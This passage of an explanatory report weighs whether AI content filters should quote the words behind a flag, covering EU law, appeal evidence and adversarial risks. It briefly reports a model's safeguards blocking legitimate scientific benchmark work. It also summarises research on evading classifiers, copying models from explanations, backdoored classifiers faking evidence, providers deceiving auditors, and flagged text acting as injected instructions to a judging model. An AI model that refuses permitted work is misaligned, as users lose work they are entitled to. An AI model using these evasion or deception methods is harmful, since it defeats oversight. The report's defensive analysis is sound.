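|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A statement of reasons | It reaches the post, and sometimes the words | Only if the service counts as hosting |
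| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | An internal complaint, then an outside ruling | Not directly | Mostly not to private chats |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation and human review | It can | Perhaps to automated bans |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role | Only as a main element of the decision | Not to ordinary filters |

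Article 17 requires a hosting service to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their content, or suspends their account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool that helps users understand and challenge such decisions. The statement must give "the facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and disclose any use of automation, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

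Article 17 of the DSA doesn't mention quotations. The German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues in its complaint against Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), that the facts must include which specific content the company restricted. This is an advocate's reading, but it is hard to see how a user could contest a decision without knowing this. Article 17 also requires reasons to be as precise as is reasonably possible and to let the user appeal effectively. Naming a 17-word post is nearly as good as quoting it, but for a 5,000-word essay the precision requirement is a fair argument for identifying the passage, particularly if the filter has already marked it.

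The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose ruling doesn't bind the platform. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so if the Act covered their accounts, they should still have had a way to challenge the decision after receiving a message that no further review was possible.

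This scheme doesn't fit chatbots well. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores content and spreads it to the public at the user's request, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first such designation for a chatbot. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks and undergo yearly independent audits. It alone doesn't make ChatGPT a hosting service, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI owes suspended ChatGPT users a statement of reasons.

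Data-protection law depends less on the type of service. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually demand human review and contest the outcome, and Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data were used in the assessment and how, and that a complicated formula was not a sufficient explanation.

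The Court added that it could be enough to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. That is close to a deletion or substitution test. In the running example, a company could tell the user that the filter would not have flagged the request without "my ex", which would explain the decision better than a plausible quotation. The judgment therefore favours faithful evidence, although the Court was not considering filters or quotations.

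A single refusal from a chatbot probably isn't serious enough for Article 22 to apply, but losing an account that one's work depends on might be. The right may also not apply if an employee makes a genuine decision before the ban. That defence is weaker if the employee merely approves whatever the filter flags, because the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as the decision if others rely on it heavily.

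Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in the Act, in areas such as recruitment, education and credit. Filtering chatbot messages isn't on that list, so the article doesn't cover an ordinary ban from a chatbot. It could cover a decision based on a tool that flags cheating during exams.

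### Do explanations and appeals work?

The best-known field evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for automated notices. But moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn. Fewer removals also show that users followed the rules better, not that anyone overturned a mistaken removal.

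In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report an online experiment in which participants faced an unfavourable moderation decision with either some form of appeal or no way to appeal. None of the appeal designs made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave people a greater sense of control. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision but also objected to automation and inconsistent enforcement. Quoting the text behind a flag would address only the dispute over the decision. The experiment measured perceptions, though, and an appeals process could correct many errors without improving how people see the system.

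Reversal figures also need careful interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body certified under the Digital Services Act, said in its first transparency report in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its rulings went against the platform. That total included default rulings, which it issues when a platform fails to send the disputed content. Default rulings show how much an appeal depends on having the text, but they aren't evidence that the platform misjudged it.

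The EU also collects statements of reasons from platforms in a public database. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million of them from November 2023 and concluded that compliance remained a problem, because the database's structure leaves platforms wide discretion over what they disclose. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci checked 353 million entries from eight social media platforms against the companies' own reports and found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent.

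Even perfect entries would be of limited use for auditing filters, because platforms must leave out personal data and the entries don't reproduce the posts. A researcher can count how often a platform attributes a flag to automation or cites a given rule, but can't read the message to see whether the flag was right. Adding quotations would help researchers check flags on short threats and insults, but it would also publish words the platform had removed, sometimes about identifiable people. Giving vetted researchers a random sample of full messages would avoid most of that problem.

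### Review behind the filters

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. A model card describes how a system was built, how well it performs and where it fails. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), the classifier gives each image a score to guide human reviewers, so it is a score-only filter. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that outside organisations can use it free of charge only if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to the US clearing house for such material.

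OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first estimate. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 with the same 100 among them, so the abusive share would rise from 10% to 19%.

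Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises other figures reported by partners. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The ban rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a company may have good reasons not to ban someone after a correct flag. Neither figure measures the share of harmless images that the classifier flags.

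In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's classifier caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and note that no one can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish such cards.

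An appeal would not have revealed this fault, because a missed image produces no flag, notice or quotation, and the child in it has no account to appeal from. Human review wouldn't reveal it either, since OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says that its experts look only at what a classifier has flagged. Finding the fault required a test set whose correct answers were already known.

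A rule that filters must show their evidence can't fully apply to images of this kind, because a company can't lawfully send the picture back to the user. It could still give the file name and upload time, which would be enough for someone like Rodney to say that the file wasn't hers. ChatGPT's new warnings make it even harder to contest a flag. When a user appears to be seeking abuse material, OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, with longer restrictions for repeated violations. A novelist or survivor who was wrongly flagged would have to explain the conversation without being able to reread it. If OpenAI gave the user a reference number and kept the conversation for the reviewer, the user could still appeal without getting the material back.

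### What outsiders can measure

People outside a company can test some filters by using them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards disrupted independent tests of the model. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. Exam questions are a reasonable stand-in for legitimate scientific work, so a drop that large supports the complaints of researchers who said the filters interfered with their work.

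On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards sent to an older model, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. Testers can use results like these to estimate how often a filter interrupts harmless work, but without cited evidence they can only guess which words caused the interruptions.

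Records of appeals are a poorer guide, because the success rate depends partly on who chooses to appeal. Suppose a filter raises 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong. When notices give only a score, 50 of the wrongly flagged users appeal, along with 200 of the rightly flagged ones. If reviewers decide every case correctly, 20% of appeals succeed. If the notices instead quote the offending words, the same 50 wrongly flagged users appeal, but only 50 of the others do, because the rest recognise that they broke the rule. The success rate rises to 50%, although the number of mistakes corrected is the same. The company benefits from having 150 fewer appeals to review, but it could easily present the higher rate as fairer treatment.

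None of the 2026 cases compares users who saw a quotation with similar users who didn't. Meta, Discord, Anthropic and OpenAI also chose which figures to release, usually after a complaint or at a product launch. So it isn't known whether citing evidence would have got Hanson's business back sooner or helped most wrongly flagged chatbot users.

A company could find out at little cost by randomly adding the quotation to half of its notices and leaving the appeals process unchanged. Independent reviewers would then judge all the flags in the trial, including those nobody appealed, without knowing which notice the user had received. The company would compare the share of wrongly flagged users in each half who got the decision reversed. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% reliably, the trial would need about 385 wrongly flagged users in each half. If one flag in ten is wrong, that means about 7,700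 flags in total, or 39 hours of reading at the pace of the Snapchat moderators. The reviewers should also record how many rightly flagged users won their appeals.

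## Adversaries: how an evidence requirement can be exploited

If a company quotes the offending words in its notices, everyone it flags will see them, including people who meant harm. Some will appeal, and others will reword the message and try again. A vendor can also supply innocent-looking evidence for a bad decision, quoted words can influence whoever reads the report, and a filter that must always quote has to let some harm through.

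### Showing senders which words to change

The best measurement comes from *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021), which describes an editing tool they built around a toxicity classifier. The tool marked the words the classifier gave most attention, showed a live score and suggested replacements. Fifty crowdworkers each edited four toxic comments in a plain editor and four with the tool. Another 1,458 people then rated the edits without knowing which were made with the tool.

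The classifier still flagged 9.9% of the edits made in the plain editor but only 2.4% of those made with the tool. But human raters judged the tool-made edits toxic more often than the plain-editor ones. Both kinds of edit kept the original meaning about 60% of the time. The tool helped people avoid being flagged without making their comments less hurtful, even though they weren't trying to evade the classifier.

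The tool also showed scores and suggested wording, so marking words alone could have a much smaller effect. About 90% of the edits passed without any help, which left the tool little room to raise the pass rate. A stricter filter might leave more room.

OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, has field data on how people respond when told that a filter has flagged their comment. According to SalesTechStar's *Audience Engagement and Conversation Platform OpenWeb Releases Case Study*, 34% of the commenters who received a warning in mid-2020 edited their comment, and 54% of those edits made it acceptable immediately, or about 18% of everyone warned. In January 2021, when warnings appeared on 1.9 million comments, 33% of users edited and 30% posted anyway, OpenWeb reports. These figures don't distinguish edits that removed an insult from edits that disguised it. ADL's *Posting Content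 and Comments*, a design guide from a US anti-hate group, quotes a practitioner who saw some attempts to trick such a system, "but not as much as we thought". Someone seeking help with a weapon would have more reason to persist than someone insulting a columnist.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that companies exaggerate this danger. In their account, a disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions hold:

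- The system measures an imperfect stand-in for what matters.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost.
- The change improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

A text filter meets the two conditions about change far more easily than most systems, because anyone can change a sentence with little effort, whereas a loan applicant can't change their age. The risk depends on how well the filter tracks meaning. Quoting the flagged text helps the user comply if the only way to get the running example accepted is to remove the threat, but it helps them evade the filter if a different wording of the same threat would pass.

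ADL recommends limiting how often a user can revise a rejected comment and adding a delay between attempts. This slows down evaders, but an honest user whose harmless message keeps triggering the filter will also run out of attempts.

### Reconstructing the filter

Detailed explanations can also help an outsider copy a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied explanations based on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would alter the output. For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals the whole model.

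Larger models take more queries to copy, but each gradient still reveals far more than a score. A network with 1,000 inputs and one layer of 50 hidden units has 50 × 1,000 + 50 = 50,050 parameters. A score supplies one number per query and a gradient supplies 1,000, so the minimum falls from roughly 50,000 queries to about 50. Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a number of queries close to this minimum is enough. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 when queries returned only labels.

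A quotation reveals much less than a gradient. The running example has 17 words, so it has 153 possible unbroken quotations, while a score with two decimal places has 101 possible values. By this crude count, one quotation reveals about as much as one score, which many services already return. Whether the information suits the attack matters more than the amount. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. The 13 studies of model copying used images, tables and graphs, so they don't show how much quoted words would help someone copy a text filter.

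Withholding explanations doesn't remove the risk of copying, because some attackers derive their own explanations from the model's ordinary predictions. Defences also vary in how well they work. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, slightly distorting the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Query limits make copying harder, but an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. An operator can still reduce the risk by returning a quotation without a score for each word, though honest users then learn less about how the filter weighed their text.

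### Innocent-looking evidence

A vendor might want to hide a filter's faults from a customer or regulator. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that this was possible with both attribution methods. One of the paper's classifiers judged criminal defendants entirely by race. LIME and SHAP test altered copies of records, which look different from real ones, so the researchers trained a second classifier to recognise the copies and send them to a harmless rule. Real defendants were still judged by race, but the explanations pointed to an irrelevant feature. Developers can inflate deletion scores in a similar way.

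Later work hasn't removed the problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof that such deception remains possible even when an auditor can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards. The vendor may not need a hidden classifier. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considers a provider who picks the most flattering of several valid explanations. These often varied so much that the selected ones didn't stand out. A filter's vendor would have a similar choice whenever a request contained two passages that could each justify the flag.

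The paper recommends standard, reproducible procedures over trying to detect the selection afterwards. For a filter, this would mean that the vendor decides in advance how quotations are chosen and lets an auditor rerun that method. The vendor would then have to keep old versions available and give the auditor more access.

Someone who tampers with a filter's training data can also produce misleading evidence. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) tested classifiers that behaved normally unless a text contained a hidden trigger, which made them return the attacker's chosen label. They checked whether the words in each classifier's short explanation came from the text. On four of five datasets, fewer than 2% of the attacks passed this check, and it rejected at most 3.7% of clean texts.

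The check was much less effective when the attacker had also trained the classifier to give convincing explanations. Liu and Zou then added checks that ran the classifier on the quoted words alone, on the text without them, and on separate parts of the text. The table gives the share of attacks that still got through, averaged over four types of attack on one model.

| Clean texts rejected | Word check alone | With the extra checks |
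|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 55% |
| 20% | 67% | 46% |

One weakness is that the compromised classifier checks its own evidence. A separate model would judge it better but cost more to run. Liu and Zou call explanations "useful traces, not certificates", which also fairly describes quotations.

A human reviewer may not catch the deception. *When AI Persuades* (2026), a study with 205 participants, found that people kept nearly all their trust in wrong recommendations when they relied on manipulated explanations. The effect was strongest where the recommendation was hard to verify. This is another reason to show reviewers the whole message, though it takes longer to read.

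A provider can also hide a disparity between groups by changing its answers during an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how few changes this takes. In a test of 400 queries divided equally between two groups, each answer changes one group's rate by half a percentage point, so changing two answers hides a one-point disparity. The paper proposes an audit in which the provider can't tailor its changes to the test queries and must alter many more answers to hide the same disparity.

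### Handling the sender's words safely

Quoting a flagged message copies the sender's words into the report. If another model reads the report to sort flags or decide appeals, it may follow those words as instructions instead of only assessing them.

An operator can avoid this by reporting positions instead of copied text. In the running example, the report would contain "characters 30 to 79", and a program would display the passage only when a reviewer opened the case. This also keeps private messages out of routine logs. But positions are useless if the company has deleted or reformatted the original, and a filter that generates text may count characters wrongly. Such a filter could write the quotation first and have a program find its position, provided the quotation matches the original.

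In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of models against professional codes of ethics, the judging model cited 1,343 fragments as evidence of violations. An exact search found only 62.3% of them in the text. Another 288 differed only in formatting, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 didn't appear at all. Ignoring formatting would raise the match rate to about 84%. Also accepting partial matches would raise it to 94%, but would let altered quotations through.

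A fixed output format leaves less room for the sender's words to affect later steps. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a program standardises punctuation and spaces, then accepts a quotation only if it is an unbroken passage of at least two words and eight characters. The program sets the final verdict from the accepted evidence, and no model can override the rules. A safety filter would need different length limits, since a single slur can be good evidence.

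*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses a similar record, made up of short exact quotations, risk categories and one edit that should reverse the verdict. The model that writes the record can't change the verdict. A filter's report could likewise combine positions with a rule and role tags chosen from fixed lists. Some context won't fit any tag, though, and adding a free-text field would bring back part of the risk.

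If a second model has to judge the passage, it must read the text, so the operator should mark the passage as untrusted data, restrict the model to a few fixed answers and give it no power over the account. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) found that when a question leaves room for interpretation, a comment favouring one reading can change a model's decision without changing any fact. It recommends recording the source of every entry and letting only authorised sources change a decision.

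Many appeals are comments of that kind. The user who argues that the rule bans sending threats but not drafting them may be right, but a model shouldn't accept that reading just because the user proposes it. Under the paper's approach, the argument would take effect only if an authorised reviewer agreed. That protects the decision but takes staff time, and it fails if the system mislabels who wrote what.

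### Harm without a quotation

If a filter must quote text to flag a message, people who know this have a reason to spread harmful content across the message so that no passage is harmful on its own. Wu and colleagues found that filters performed much worse on disguised text.

The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) replaces a verdict with "not enough information" if it can't show the passage that supports it. A filter that did the same would let the message through, so flags without a quotation need the human review proposed earlier. If a tenth of the 10,890 flags in the earlier workload example went to human review and needed a second reading, that would add about 5.5 hours of work. An adversary could add more by sending many messages that the filter flags but can't support with a quotation.

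That route helps only if the filter detects something. To find harmful messages that it misses entirely, reviewers would have to check a random sample of unflagged messages, which takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. In the same example, the filter misses 100 harmful messages among about 989,000 unflagged ones. Reading 10,000 of these would take about 50 hours, nearly as long as reviewing every flag, and would find one miss on average. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

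An operator could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from messages that a differently designed filter flags, and checking a few others at random. Either way, employees would read private messages that nobody had reason to suspect. Testing the filter on messages known to be harmful would avoid that intrusion and cost less, but it would only reveal failures on the kinds of harm the tester thought to include.

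### Secrecy or contestability

Withholding the text behind a flag is easiest to defend when a single request that gets past the filter could do great harm. If the filter misses a request for help with a weapon, a later review can't take back the answer. Quoting the flagged text would help the sender choose the next attempt. The *RECAST* results show how people can get text past a classifier while leaving the harm in place, and *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) cites research finding that telling people how to get a better outcome can make a classifier less accurate.

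The main reply is that determined senders learn what gets flagged by trial and error anyway. Wright and colleagues make this argument for releasing their tool, noting that people already reword their messages to avoid automated moderation. Someone with one harmless request is more likely to give up, so secrecy may hinder honest users more than evaders. Participants interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) also said that users are confused when platforms don't explain which rule they broke, and that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to suggest improvements.

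Secrecy also has a theoretical drawback. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the classifier can multiply the worst-case limit on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets how the average weights past classifiers. With γ at 0.9, that is a factor of 10. Because the model is simplified and the limit is for the worst case, the result doesn't predict how often a real filter would err, but it shows that secrecy isn't automatically safer.

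The argument from trial and error is strong where people can retry freely, but weaker where the operator limits attempts and can link accounts controlled by the same person. Repeated attempts take time and leave a trail the operator can look for, and quoting the flagged text reduces the number an adversary needs.

These considerations favour showing reviewers more of the evidence than senders, and showing senders less when the danger is greater. For ordinary harassment, the sender should usually see the rule and the quoted words. For weapons, the company could name the rule and the file or message that triggered the flag but withhold the passage. That would still help a scientist whose attached paper triggered the flag. In both cases, reviewers should see everything and independent auditors should see a sample, because otherwise the company could use secrecy to hide its mistakes. Cofone and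 Strandburg suggest publishing error rates for different groups, which doesn't help anyone game the system. If those rates look suspicious, they would make companies justify further secrecy.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) warns that an incomplete explanation can lead people to make changes that hurt them, and shows that counterfactual explanations avoid this problem. But counterfactual explanations are also especially useful to someone trying to evade or copy the filter.

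None of these studies measures how much a quotation alone helps people evade a current safety filter. A controlled test could show some participants only the rule and others the rule and the quoted words, with no scores or suggested wording. Some participants would have harmless requests that the filter had wrongly flagged, and others would have requests that broke a low-risk rule. The researchers would count attempts and have people judge whether the accepted messages still broke the rule. If quotations mostly helped participants with harmless requests, the case for secrecy would weaken. If they mostly helped the other participants get harmful messages accepted, the company should show quotations only to reviewers.
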